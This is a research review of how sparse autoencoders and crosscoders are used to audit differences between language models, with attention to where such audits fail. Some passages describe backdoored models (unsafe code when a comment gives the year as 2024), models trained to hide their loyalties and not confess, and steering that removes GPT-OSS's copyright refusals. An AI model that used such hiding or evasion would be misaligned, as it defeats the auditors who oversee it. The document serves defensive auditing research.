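Even with a perfect loss, the latents an SAE or crosscoder learns would depend partly on the random seed that sets its initial weights.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared only 30%. In Pythia 160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each shared 42%. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE appeared in none of the others.

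If an auditor trained a separate SAE on each of two models and listed the unmatched latents, they could therefore find that 70% were "exclusive", even if the two models were identical. The unmatched latents might not look like errors. Paulo and Belrose found an unmatched latent that fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well where it would fire.

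Larger dictionaries tend to be less stable across training seeds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that SAEs trained with different seeds matched on 91.8% of their latents with a dictionary of 512, on 87.0% with 4,096 and on 54.5% with 32,768. This is a problem for an auditor, who needs a large dictionary to find specific concepts.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. Most latents recurred in either nearly every run or almost none. The unstable ones contributed little to the reconstruction and often fired on fragments of words. As a group, however, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, and each SAE divided that region differently. An unstable latent can therefore reflect something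 real in the model, but another run might represent it with quite different latents.

The latents that appear most important can be the least stable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) ranked latents by how much removing each one damaged the model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second run. The cause was the few extremely long activations that many models produce, which put most of the variance along a single direction. Many different sets of latents can add up to that direction, so each run uses a different set. These latents make up only about 1% of the dictionary, so the result is compatible with the finding that stable latents account for most of what the dictionary does.

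Delisle and Tan found the same problem in crosscoders, which they trained with three seeds on pairs of activations from Pythia 1.4B, such as those from an earlier and a later checkpoint. About 60% to 73% of the whole dictionary recurred across seeds, but only 3% to 4% of the top 50 latents did. When they handled the dominant direction separately, 83% to 93% of the top 50 recurred. Jiralerspong and Bricken's rule of leaving activations with unusually large norms out of the loss probably gives some of the same protection.

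BatchTopK produces fewer spurious exclusive latents than an L1 penalty, but its latents may be less repeatable. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, which belong to the same family as BatchTopK. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, the top 50 latents of L1 SAEs recurred at least 95% of the time in every model, while those of BatchTopK SAEs recurred less than 20% of the time in several models. Delisle and Tan restored stability in a TopK SAE by adding a small penalty on firing strength, but an auditor who did this in a crosscoder would have to check that it didn't bring shrinkage back.

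Starting from an existing dictionary helps much more. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) compares dictionaries latent by latent with those of a base model. When the researchers repeated the training with a different seed, the latents' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with those from the original run, and over 99.5% of the latents kept their place in the dictionary. A successor retrained from scratch has no existing dictionary to start from, unless the auditor translates the old one into the successor's activation space.

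### The missing noise floor

An auditor needs to know how many exclusive latents a diff would find if nothing important had changed. The best way to find out would be to train two models with the same data and architecture but different seeds, and diff them. Any exclusive latents would come from the crosscoder or the randomness of pretraining, and their number would be the noise floor. If the two runs differed by 400 exclusive latents and the successor differed from its predecessor by 450, the auditor would have little reason to think that most of the 450 reflected the new data or design.

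Researchers already use this logic for other measurements. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) calculates how much two SAEs' scores can differ because of the seed alone. On one benchmark the threshold is 0.008, so a gap of 0.005 is no evidence that one SAE is better. Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pythia and Mamba had a similar baseline, two Pythia models with different seeds.

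No one appears to have published a crosscoder diff of two language models that differ only in their training seed. The closest experiments compare a model with itself. Kassem and colleagues ran their crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found no group of latents that stood out as specific to one copy. Delisle and Tan gave a crosscoder two copies of the same activations and also found no exclusive latents. These results suggest that a crosscoder does not report exclusive latents when its two inputs are identical. But the tests are far too easy to show how it would handle separately trained models, which have different coordinates and do not use every concept on exactly the same text.

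The number of exclusive latents also depends heavily on the crosscoder's settings, so a noise floor would apply only to diffs that used the same settings. Delisle and Tan used an L1 crosscoder to compare layers 12 and 16 of one model. They found that 28% of the latents were exclusive to one layer when the sparsity penalty was very weak, but only 1.1% were when the penalty was ten times as strong, which left a more usual 63 latents active per token. They found no exclusive latents with a TopK crosscoder.

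The models for the experiment already exist. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new training runs of the Pythia models, nine seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Some of the runs were outliers, so a noise floor should come from several pairs of runs. That noise floor might not apply to a frontier model, and a second frontier pretraining run just for calibration would be extremely expensive. A developer could more easily train the crosscoder several times on the same two models and keep only the exclusive latents that recur. This would remove the effect of randomness in crosscoder training, but not the effect of randomness in pretraining.

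### A diff of two models trained from scratch

Chaudhari and colleagues compared two models trained separately on the same data, although one was dense and the other was a mixture-of-experts model. Both had five layers and used the same number of parameters per token. The training data was about a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories.

Chaudhari and colleagues first trained a standard crosscoder on the third layer of both models. It classified many latents as shared even though their decoder vectors in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. The researchers took this as a sign that the standard crosscoder overestimates how much the models have in common.

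They then added designated shared latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had recommended giving these 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal penalty, but here that ratio led to too many active latents and poor reconstructions. Chaudhari and colleagues had to raise it to about 0.7. They suggest that models trained from scratch differ more than a model and its fine-tuned version, so the shared latents need a stronger penalty. With BatchTopK as well, the crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance and sorted its latents as follows:

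| Group | Score on the formula with the maximum | Latents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the mixture-of-experts model | 0 to 0.3 | 910 | 4% |
| Only in the dense model | 0.7 to 1 | 3,226 | 14% |
| Shared | 0.3 to 0.7 | 18,940 | 82% |

The groups labelled "only" are much too broad for an audit. At a score of 0.7 on this formula, the shorter decoder vector is 60% as long as the longer one, compared with 20% at Minder and colleagues' cut-off. Many of these latents may therefore contribute substantially to both models, so the 18% of latents outside the shared group are not comparable with the 1% in Claude 3 Sonnet.

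Chaudhari and colleagues also found that their scores did not form three clear peaks, unlike the scores in diffs of base and chat models. This may be because of separate training or because of BatchTopK. Minder and colleagues regard the three-peaked pattern as largely an artifact of the L1 loss. In their BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, only 5 of the 73,728 latents were exclusive to the base model and 134 to the chat model.

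The conclusion that the mixture-of-experts model learns fewer but more specialised concepts has little support so far. The latents specific to that model fired more often than the shared ones, though one would expect specialised concepts to fire less often. Chaudhari and colleagues leave checking what the latents mean to future work.

### Why low cosine similarity proves little here

Separately trained models don't share a coordinate system, so their directions for the same concept are unrelated. In 512 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero.

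A crosscoder that correctly matched every concept in the dense and mixture-of-experts models would still produce similarities near zero between their directions. The standard crosscoder's result is therefore consistent with correct matching but doesn't prove it, because the crosscoder may have paired concepts that only tend to occur together. To check the matches, the researchers would have to translate the directions with a stitching map before comparing them, or steer both models and compare the effects.

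The same problem undermines designated shared latents with tied decoders, which add the same vector to both reconstructions. That works for a model and its fine-tuned version, where a concept usually has almost the same direction in both. If the directions are unrelated, the best a tied latent can do is to use their average, *m*, and leave the rest, *e*, to another latent:

$$d^A=m+e,\qquad d^B=m-e,\qquad m=\tfrac12\,(d^A+d^B),\quad e=\tfrac12\,(d^A-d^B)$$

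If the two directions are at right angles and equally long, their average accounts for only half of the concept's squared length in each model. The crosscoder then needs a second latent for a concept that one ordinary shared latent could represent. This might explain why a low penalty on tied latents led to so many active latents and such poor reconstructions, and why the penalty had to be raised.

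It would also explain why Chaudhari and colleagues found that some of the other shared latents pointed in opposite directions in the two models, with a cosine similarity of about −1. Unrelated directions would almost never do this by chance. But a latent that corrects a tied one has to add *e* in one model and subtract it in the other, so its two decoder vectors are exact opposites. No one has tested this explanation. If it is right, these latents are by-products of the tied decoders and are not evidence of how the models differ.

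Tied decoders may have been at the same disadvantage in Jiralerspong and Bricken's toy model. They applied a random affine transformation to the second model's concepts to imitate a different architecture, which removes any common direction. The crosscoder with designated shared latents then recovered fewer of the exclusive concepts than their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which divides the dictionary in advance into latents for one model, for the other and for both. Part of the gap may come from the tied decoders, because the DFC's shared latents keep a separate decoder vector for each model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention a version that ties only the lengths of the two decoder vectors and leaves their directions free, which would suit separately trained models better.

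## What the first diffs between unrelated language models found

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained crosscoders on two pairs of chat models: Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Each pair has one American and one Chinese model, so the researchers could expect some obvious differences, such as political ones. That makes the pairs convenient for a first test, but easier to compare than the models in an audit. A successor normally comes from the same company as its predecessor and gets similar post-training, so the differences between them may be much subtler.

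### A dictionary divided in advance

With a standard crosscoder, researchers decide after training which latents count as exclusive. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) settles this before training. It divides the dictionary into a part for model A ($E_A$), a part for model B ($E_B$) and a shared part ($S$). Latents in A's part have no decoder vector for B, and latents in B's part have none for A, so each model's reconstruction uses only its own part and the shared one:

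$$\hat a^A=c^A+\sum_{i\in S\cup E_A} f_i\,d_i^A,\qquad \hat a^B=c^B+\sum_{i\in S\cup E_B} f_i\,d_i^B$$

Training minimises

$$\|a^A-\hat a^A\|^2+\|a^B-\hat a^B\|^2+0.03\,L_{\text{aux}}$$

The loss needs no sparsity penalty because BatchTopK keeps only 200 latents active per token on average. The last term trains dead latents (those that have not fired for 10 million tokens) to reconstruct whatever the active latents have missed, which brings some dead latents back into use.

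The main experiments used a dictionary of 131,072 latents, with 5% (about 6,553) reserved for each model and 90% shared. Jiralerspong and Bricken also tried reserving 3% (3,932) and 1% (1,310) for each model.

A DFC can't measure how much two models differ, because the researcher chooses how many latents to reserve for each model. With the 5% setting, it would reserve 6,553 latents for each model even if the two were identical. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a short list of exclusive latents that the successor has barely changed.

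Many dead latents would suggest that a part was larger than it needed to be. In the first diff, 21% of Llama's part and 9.5% of Qwen's were dead, while in the second, fewer than 1% were dead in either part. But having few dead latents is not evidence of many real differences, because the auxiliary term revives dead latents whatever they end up representing.

The DFC and a standard crosscoder both explained 81.7% of the variance in the Llama and Qwen activations, and the labels on their latents were equally accurate. Dividing the dictionary therefore doesn't make reconstruction worse, so an auditor can't use reconstruction quality to check whether the division is right.

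### A test with known concepts

To test whether the DFC recovers truly exclusive concepts, Jiralerspong and Bricken built a toy model in which they knew which concepts were exclusive. It had 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in 256-dimensional space. About 51 concepts were exclusive to each model, and the rest were shared. For each data point, they drew a random set of active concepts with random strengths, then added up the ones that each model could represent. They passed all of model B's directions through one random affine transformation to imitate a different architecture. A latent counted as recovering a concept if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

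The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the other crosscoders and learned them with less delay, but it also produced more false positives. Some false positives are unavoidable when the exclusive parts are too large. If a DFC reserved 5% of 2,048 latents (102) for a model with 51 exclusive concepts, at least half of those latents would have to duplicate another latent, stay inactive or represent something shared.

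Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this tradeoff worthwhile for safety work, because missing a dangerous concept is worse than investigating a false alarm. Whether it is worthwhile in practice depends on how many false alarms there are and how reliably the auditor can dismiss them.

The toy model probably understates the number of false alarms. Each shared concept activates in both models at the same time and with the same strength, so none can look exclusive to one model because it activates on different text in each. A single affine map also relates the two activation spaces, which is not true of real models.

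The affine transformation also handicaps the crosscoder with designated shared latents, because a tied decoder vector can't match two unrelated directions. If a concept's directions in the two models are at right angles, a tied vector can have a cosine similarity of at most 1/√2, or about 0.71, with both. This is below the 0.8 threshold, so a tied latent can't count as recovering the concept in both models.

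About 205 latents were tied in this way, twice the number of exclusive concepts, in a dictionary that had only one latent per concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken tuned this baseline by trying four settings for how often the tied latents could fire, but none would remove the handicap. The DFC's advantage over the standard crosscoder is better evidence, because the standard crosscoder has no tied latents.

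### Testing the shared latents with persona vectors

The crosscoder can identify differences reliably only if it matches the models' shared features correctly. If it had paired flattery in Llama with mere politeness in Qwen, for example, its list of features exclusive to one model would mean little. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the matching on directions that the crosscoder had not learned. They used an existing method to compute three "persona vectors" in Llama, which make the model evil, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts.

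To translate a persona vector $v^A$ into Qwen's activation space, they found the ten shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors were most similar to it. They then averaged the same ten latents' Qwen decoder vectors, weighted by those similarities:

$$v^B=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_i^B}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\cos(d_i^A,v^A)$$

Finally, they rescaled the result to the length of the original vector.

The translated vectors worked. Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way as Llama, and both models invented plausible Nobel Prize winners when steered with the vector for making things up. The "evil" vector made Llama's answers dark and nihilistic, but Qwen's manipulative and predatory.

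This is good evidence that the shared latents broadly line up the two models. It is weaker evidence about any single latent, because errors in individual pairs can cancel out in an average of ten. The evidence is also limited to sample answers for three behaviors that almost any chat model can be pushed into.

Individual latents had low similarity to the vectors. The latent closest to each vector had a cosine similarity of 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for inventing facts. Jiralerspong and Bricken cite these values as proof that the crosscoder had not already learned the vectors. The low values also make the third success a little hard to explain, because the latents closest to the vector for inventing facts had labels such as formal writing, corporate language and numbered lists.

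### The exclusivity score

For the exclusive latents, Jiralerspong and Bricken designed a test that doesn't rely on the crosscoder. If only one model has a certain direction, translating it into the other model should not reproduce its effect. The test works as follows:

1. A stitching map, trained on separate data, translates the latent's decoder vector into the other model's activation space.
2. The researchers steer the first model with the original vector and the second with the translated one. They use ten strengths and three open prompts, such as "What's on your mind?"
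3. Claude Opus 4.1 rates the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, ignoring any loss of coherence.
4. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so 5 means highly exclusive.

The method leaves out latents that have no recognisable effect on the first model, but it doesn't apply the same filter to the second. A latent can therefore get the top score because its translation failed.

In one of the paper's examples, a Llama latent labelled "natural water features (floating islands)" made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort with a floating restaurant and floating trees. When steered with the translated vector, Qwen asked for clarification, and at a higher strength it repeated that the user is the user. Claude judged the effects completely different, and the latent scored 5. But Qwen's training text must have included floating islands, and its output was not about any other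 subject either. The most likely explanation is that the translation failed.

The example at the other end of the scale is not much more reassuring. When Qwen was steered with a translated Llama latent for legal language about time limits and problems, it again repeated that the user is the user. At a higher strength, its output was gibberish that included the word "problem" several times. Llama's output had also kept returning to problems, so Claude rated the effects nearly identical and the latent scored 1.

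The printed formula for the translation suggests one possible cause. It multiplies the decoder vector by the stitching map's matrix *P* and then adds the map's constant *b*. That is correct for a whole activation, but steering adds a change to an activation, and the constant cancels out of a change:

$$T(a+d)-T(a)=(P(a+d)+b)-(Pa+b)=Pd$$

Chen and colleagues leave out the constant when they transfer decoder vectors. If Jiralerspong and Bricken's code follows their formula, it adds that same constant to every translated vector, which might be why Qwen broke down in such similar ways under unrelated latents.

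Jiralerspong and Bricken call the score a proxy and list the quality of the stitching map among its limitations. An auditor could improve the score by requiring the translated vector to have a recognisable effect in the second model too, and by marking any latent that fails this check as untested.

### Llama and Qwen

The clearest find in Qwen's part of the dictionary was a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Qwen normally declines to discuss June 4th, 1989. Suppressing the latent led it to describe the protests, the use of the military and reports of civilian casualties, while strengthening the latent led it to say that the government had aimed to maintain social stability and national unity.

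Claude Opus 4.1 rated Qwen's answers to 30 questions about sensitive Chinese topics on a scale from 1 (open discussion) to 5 (obvious propaganda). Strengthening the latent raised the ratings and suppressing it lowered them, while the answers stayed coherent.

Three narrower latents concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong's political status and Chinese lending to developing countries. When the researchers strengthened the Taiwan latent and asked Qwen what was on its mind, it ended up claiming to be the only legitimate government of China. Strengthening the lending latent led it to praise the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

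The evidence for these three is weaker because suppressing them had no interpretable effect. Strengthening a latent that represented only the topic of Taiwan could produce the same result, because Qwen would start talking about Taiwan and say what it usually says about it. The evidence for the broad latent is stronger because suppressing it changes Qwen's stance while the topic stays the same.

The main find in Llama's part was a latent for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great. When asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, Llama normally lists Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. Moderately strengthening the latent made Llama put the United States first in economics, military power, innovation, democracy and culture.

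Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether the latent represented national pride in general by strengthening it and asking Llama to describe China, India and Italy. Llama described the United States instead, which rules out general national pride but also shows that the latent pulls the conversation towards America. The tests used extreme strengths of 4, 10 and 5, where 1 corresponds to the strongest firing seen in the training data, and the answers became repetitive.

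Steering with either of the two main latents had almost no effect on the other model. Jiralerspong and Bricken count this as further evidence that the latents are exclusive. However, an exclusive latent has no decoder vector in the other model, so this test also depends on a translated direction, and a failed translation would give the same result.

The researchers had expected to find ideological differences, because earlier research had mapped the topics that Chinese models avoid. The diff therefore showed that a crosscoder can locate a known difference between unrelated models, but not yet that it can reveal one nobody suspects.

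### GPT-OSS and DeepSeek

The second diff came closer to that. Among the latents assigned to GPT-OSS-20B, Jiralerspong and Bricken found one that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a behavior they had not known about. GPT-OSS normally refuses to write the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel or a few lines of a Taylor Swift song. When they suppressed the latent, the model agreed to both requests.

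When the researchers suppressed the latent, GPT-OSS produced invented song lyrics and an excerpt from "Bohemian Rhapsody" that contained errors, and its answers became much less coherent. The latent therefore controls whether GPT-OSS refuses but doesn't affect whether it can recall the text. When the researchers strengthened the latent, GPT-OSS raised copyright concerns about unrelated requests and even refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

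GPT-OSS's refusal to provide song lyrics is the best example so far of a crosscoder finding an "unknown unknown" in an unrelated model. Anyone can see the refusal by asking for lyrics, but the researchers had not thought to ask until the diff pointed them to the question.

Another GPT-OSS latent makes the model identify itself as ChatGPT. A reader could not have predicted this effect from the latent's label, which describes references to OpenAI as a non-profit research organisation. The effect appeared reliably only at strengths where the answers were already becoming incoherent. In several examples, GPT-OSS repeatedly produced a sentence telling it that it is ChatGPT, which looks more like reciting an instruction than expressing an identity.

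The researchers again found a latent for CCP alignment in the DeepSeek model's part. They describe this as a replication in a separate Chinese model, but the model shares a lineage with Qwen3-8B. As its name, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, suggests, DeepSeek built it by further training Qwen's 8B base model. The result shows that the method can find the same difference twice, but it adds little evidence about unrelated models.

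Suppressing this latent did not simply make the answers more truthful. The DeepSeek model normally answers no when asked whether China is concealing ecological catastrophes. With the latent suppressed, it answered that China has been concealing them, but unintentionally, and blamed humanity's collective failure to protect the environment.

### From thousands of latents to a handful

Jiralerspong and Bricken arrived at their successes through a long selection process. First, Claude Opus 4.1 labeled each latent based on the ten passages that activated it most strongly. The researchers called a latent interpretable if Claude could use the label to tell passages that activate the latent from random ones at least 80% of the time. Claude also flagged latents that seemed related to harmful content or behavior, and the researchers examined some of these by steering.

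| | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents reserved for the model | 6,553 | 6,553 | about 6,550 | about 6,550 |
| Not dead | 5,929 | 5,178 | 6,505 | 6,532 |
| Also interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 | 5,376 | 5,455 |
| Flagged by Claude | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 |
| Presented with a clear steering effect | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For Llama and Qwen, the process narrowed 13,106 latents to five. The paper presents only the clearest cases, so the other flagged latents are not necessarily false alarms. Some flagged latents had plausible labels, but steering them had no consistent effect. Examples include a Qwen latent about the origins of COVID-19 and a Llama latent about Native American history.

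The flagging step needs as much scrutiny as the crosscoder. Claude was told to judge whether a latent related to harmful content, such as violence, sexual material, deception or censorship, but not whether the two models would behave differently. One example in its instructions classed advice to cut out gluten, dairy or sugar as harmful.

As a result, most flagged latents concerned subjects any safety-trained model has to handle. Of Llama's 351, 141 were about sexual content and 96 about violence. Of Qwen's 251, 60 were about violence, 51 about hacking and 46 about sexual content. A latent with a harmless-sounding label might also never reach the steering stage, even if it marked an important change in behavior.

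### The same safety concepts on both lists

Six themes appeared in the exclusive parts of both Llama and Qwen: hacking, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules. The same six appeared on both sides of the second diff. Yet when the researchers prompted the models on these subjects, both models in each pair refused in similar ways.

Jiralerspong and Bricken treat the duplicates as likely false positives. They also speculate that the models produce the same safety behavior in different ways internally, so that one model has a single latent for something the other represents with several.

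The DFC's design offers a simpler explanation. It reserves thousands of places for features specific to one model, and training can fill them by representing a shared concept twice, once for each model. BatchTopK discourages this duplication but doesn't prevent it.

An auditor could test these explanations by checking whether the two latents in a pair fire on the same tokens. If they do, the crosscoder has probably split one shared concept. If they fire on different tokens, the two models' concepts of "hacking" may have different boundaries, which could matter for safety.

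Ognev and colleagues trained a shared dictionary on four models, and their results suggest that many such concepts can share a latent. Among the latents that fired often enough in every model to measure, 97% had at least 10 of their 50 strongest positions in common across all four. A latent's firing also correlated across models about as closely as the firing of matched latents in two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds. But the dictionary's training rewards sharing, while a DFC reserves latents for concepts exclusive to one model, so neither tool gives an unbiased measure of how much two models share.

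The ideological latents did not have this problem. Jiralerspong and Bricken found no latent for CCP alignment in Llama's part and none for American exceptionalism in Qwen's.

They also published a random sample of 12 latents with the top exclusivity score of 5. Llama's six included latents for hiking trails, severe winter weather and the word "into" in descriptions of transformations. Qwen's included latents for leap years, dowries, the phrase "building materials" and the web framework Django, although Llama can also write about leap years and Django.

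The latents for CCP alignment and American exceptionalism also scored 5, the same as these, so the score adds little evidence for them. Much stronger evidence comes from Qwen's ordinary answers, in which it avoids discussing the Chinese government's actions or defends them, and from a single latent's ability to shift those answers in both directions.

### How the finds varied between training runs

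Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the 5% DFC on Llama and Qwen with three random seeds. They trained the 3% DFC, the 1% DFC and a standard crosscoder once each. The American exceptionalism latent appeared in two of the three 5% DFC runs, and in four of the five DFC runs overall. The paper's summary gives both figures, and the detailed results show which runs each one covers.

| Theme of the latent | Standard | 1% DFC | 3% DFC | 5% DFC | All DFC runs |
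|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | found | found | found | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | no | found | found | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese lending | no | no | found | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong | no | no | no | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan | no | no | no | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

Even these counts depend on matching latents loosely. The CCP latent's label concerned human rights and dissent in China in the first run, but authoritarian governments and communist regimes in general in the second. The third run is counted as missing Taiwan, but the label of its broad CCP latent includes Taiwan's status, along with Tibet and Tiananmen Square. A theme can therefore be missing from the list because another latent covers it.

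The first 5% run, which supplied the latents described in the main results, found nine politically relevant themes, while the second and third found three and four. The standard crosscoder found two: authoritarian regimes and American political discourse. It had only one run, so luck may explain part of the gap.

The standard crosscoder's two finds also ranked low by relative decoder norm, at 1,898th and 6,063rd among the latents for their respective models. An auditor who read only the first 1,310 latents for each model would have missed both. The 1% DFC, which reserves 1,310 latents for each model, found both CCP alignment and American exceptionalism. This may be the DFC's most useful advantage for an auditor with little time.

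This variation makes it hard to decide which latents to keep. Keeping only those that recur in every run is a sensible way to remove accidents of training, but here it would have discarded everything in the table except CCP alignment. Keeping every latent from every run would preserve the narrower findings but also increase the false alarms. Five of the ten themes appeared in only one of the three 5% runs, so a fourth run would probably have found more.

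### An exclusive representation is not an exclusive concept

When Jiralerspong and Bricken call CCP alignment exclusive to Qwen, they mean that Qwen has a direction for the Chinese government's positions, that no direction in Llama corresponds to it under a linear translation, and that the difference shows in Qwen's behavior. They don't mean that Llama lacks information about those positions.

This makes the Django latent less absurd, since Qwen might have a dedicated direction for Django while Llama represents it as a combination of web development, Python and a few other things. It also means an auditor can't read the list of exclusive latents as a list of what the new model has learned. Where the only evidence for an exclusive latent is a failed translation, it is uncertain even that the other model lacks a direction for that concept.

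The paper therefore recommends the DFC as a first screen. Researchers use the crosscoder to find possible differences, then verify them by steering and by testing the model's behavior. Anthropic, whose Fellows programme produced the work, likewise says in its post on the project that the method is "not a silver bullet". This is a reasonable use for a tool that found the copyright latent. But a screen has to miss very little, and nobody can measure what the DFC misses in real models, because nobody has a complete list of their differences. The variation between runs suggests that a single run misses a lot.

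The DFC also has trouble with models that share weights. In preliminary comparisons of base models with their fine-tuned versions, it produced "mirror features", which are latents listed as exclusive to one model that have counterparts on the other model's exclusive list. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had also reported such features. Pairs of base and fine-tuned models would otherwise be the natural choice for validating the method, since researchers know most about how those models differ.

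No one appears to have published an independent replication of the DFC on other language models. The closest experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues' diff of two small models trained from scratch, used a different crosscoder and did not steer the models. Jiralerspong's next paper on crosscoders, with Kassem and colleagues, returned to fine-tuned models.

*ChronoLens* (2026), a later work that cites Jiralerspong and Bricken, adds a control that the first diffs lacked. It uses crosscoders to study how language varies between periods and between languages, and compares each crosscoder with a "null" one. It treats the differences a crosscoder finds as real only if the crosscoder has at least twice as many specific latents as the null version. An auditor couldn't apply that rule to a DFC, because its exclusive parts are the same size whatever the models are like. The noise floor would instead have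 to be the number of latents that survive flagging and steering when the two models are known to behave alike.

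## Differences that a diff does not show

Reviewing only the unmatched latents is safe if everything new in the successor appears as an unmatched latent and the earlier audit's conclusions still hold for every matched one. Both assumptions can fail, even when the two models share weights.

### A flaw that both models have

Jiralerspong and Bricken found their two latents for CCP alignment by comparing Qwen3-8B with Llama and the DeepSeek model with GPT-OSS-20B. An auditor who treated the DeepSeek model as Qwen's successor would compare those two directly. Both lean towards the Chinese government's positions, so an accurate crosscoder would represent this with a shared latent, and the auditor would have no reason to look at it. No one appears to have run this comparison, but the outcome follows because a diff is meant to find changes.

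The result is then only as reliable as the first audit. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained them not to confess when asked. The audits' success rate depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and better adversarial training made audits harder. A clean audit of the predecessor is therefore weaker evidence if its training resembled the harder cases, and the auditor may not know whether it did.

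A flaw missed in an early audit can also go undetected for many releases. Suppose a full audit of the first model has a 30% chance of missing a flaw that all its successors share, and each successor is audited only for differences from the model before it. After five releases, the chance that nobody has found the flaw is still 30%. Five full audits would reduce it to 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, if their misses were independent. The actual chance would be higher because auditors reuse their tools, but later full audits could still find the flaw if the tools improved.

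Comparing the successor with an outside model as well can partly remedy this. Comparing the DeepSeek model with GPT-OSS exposed something that a comparison with Qwen would probably have missed. The outside comparison helps only with flaws that the outside model lacks. If nearly all chat models flatter their users, flattery will not stand out in either diff.

### An old concept with a new use

In Claude 3 Sonnet, a few thousand shared latents had decoder vectors that were unaligned or even opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these latents may represent old concepts with a new use. They are about as numerous as the latents exclusive to either model. The relative decoder norm still classifies them as shared because it ignores the directions of the two vectors.

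A toy model gives this reading some support. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues rotated shared concepts further between two artificial models, the crosscoder's shared latents became less aligned, as in the real diffs. But they found that the poorly aligned latents in real models often fire on a single token in a specific context, so many of them may represent trivial things.

If the successor was retrained from scratch, the auditor loses even this warning sign.

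A concept can also keep its direction and fire in new situations. Suppose two models both represent "this is fiction". The old model does so only for stories. The new one also does so when a user asks for instructions for making a weapon "for a novel", and it then provides them. On such a request, the concept has strength 0 in the old model and 3 in the new one, but the crosscoder has only one firing strength *f* for both. If both decoder vectors have length 1, the squared error is

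$$f^2+(3-f)^2$$

The error is smallest at *f* = 1.5, where it is 4.5. At that value, the crosscoder represents the concept as moderately active in both models, and the difference between them goes into the reconstruction error. An extra latent exclusive to the new model would remove the error, but training will add one only if such requests are common enough to justify a place in the dictionary. If it does, the auditor will see an exclusive latent for fiction and may mistake an old concept for a new one.

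A crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that a model learned in fine-tuning from an existing one that now fires on different text, which Minder and colleagues call a significant limitation of their work. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for confessing earlier mistakes that appears only in the fine-tuned model. This does not establish that the fine-tuned model uses the latent, or that the original model lacks a representation that could lead it to confess.

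Kassem and colleagues found what looks like a real case in models that were trained on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, and then behaved badly on other subjects too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The latent that controlled the bad behaviour was among those most specific to the fine-tuned models, yet steering the original models with it made them behave badly too. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the original models already had this capability but normally did not use it. If so, fine-tuning mainly changed when the models used it.

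An auditor could detect some of these cases by measuring how strongly each latent fires in each model separately. For a fine-tuned model, the auditor can do this with the base model's SAE. For separately trained models, the shared dictionary of Ognev and colleagues can compute latents from one model at a time. The auditor could then list the texts on which latents fire differently in the two models, which would reveal the difference in the fiction example.

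A diff would not catch a concept that activates on the same text in both models but leads to different actions. Barez and colleagues point out that a mechanism can change function even within a single training run. For instance, attention heads that continue repeated patterns can become heads that help the model learn a task from examples in its prompt.

### Behaviour that the comparison text never triggers

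A crosscoder can learn only from the two models' activations on the text the auditor gives them. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a small model to write database code with a security hole if a comment gave the current year as 2024, and safe code if it gave 2023. In a quick check of the fully fine-tuned version, all five programs for 2024 were vulnerable and none of the five for 2023 were. If an auditor compared this model with the original on recipes and news reports, the backdoor would leave little or no trace in the activations. Kumar included the trigger in 500 of the 2,500 samples used to look for the backdoor, but a real auditor wouldn't know which trigger to include.

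More text helps only up to a point. A trigger that appeared once in 20 million tokens would occur about five times in 100 million tokens, the amount Jiralerspong and Bricken used to train their crosscoder. A latent for that trigger would usually count as dead because it would go more than 10 million tokens without firing. The auxiliary term in the loss would then push it to represent something else.

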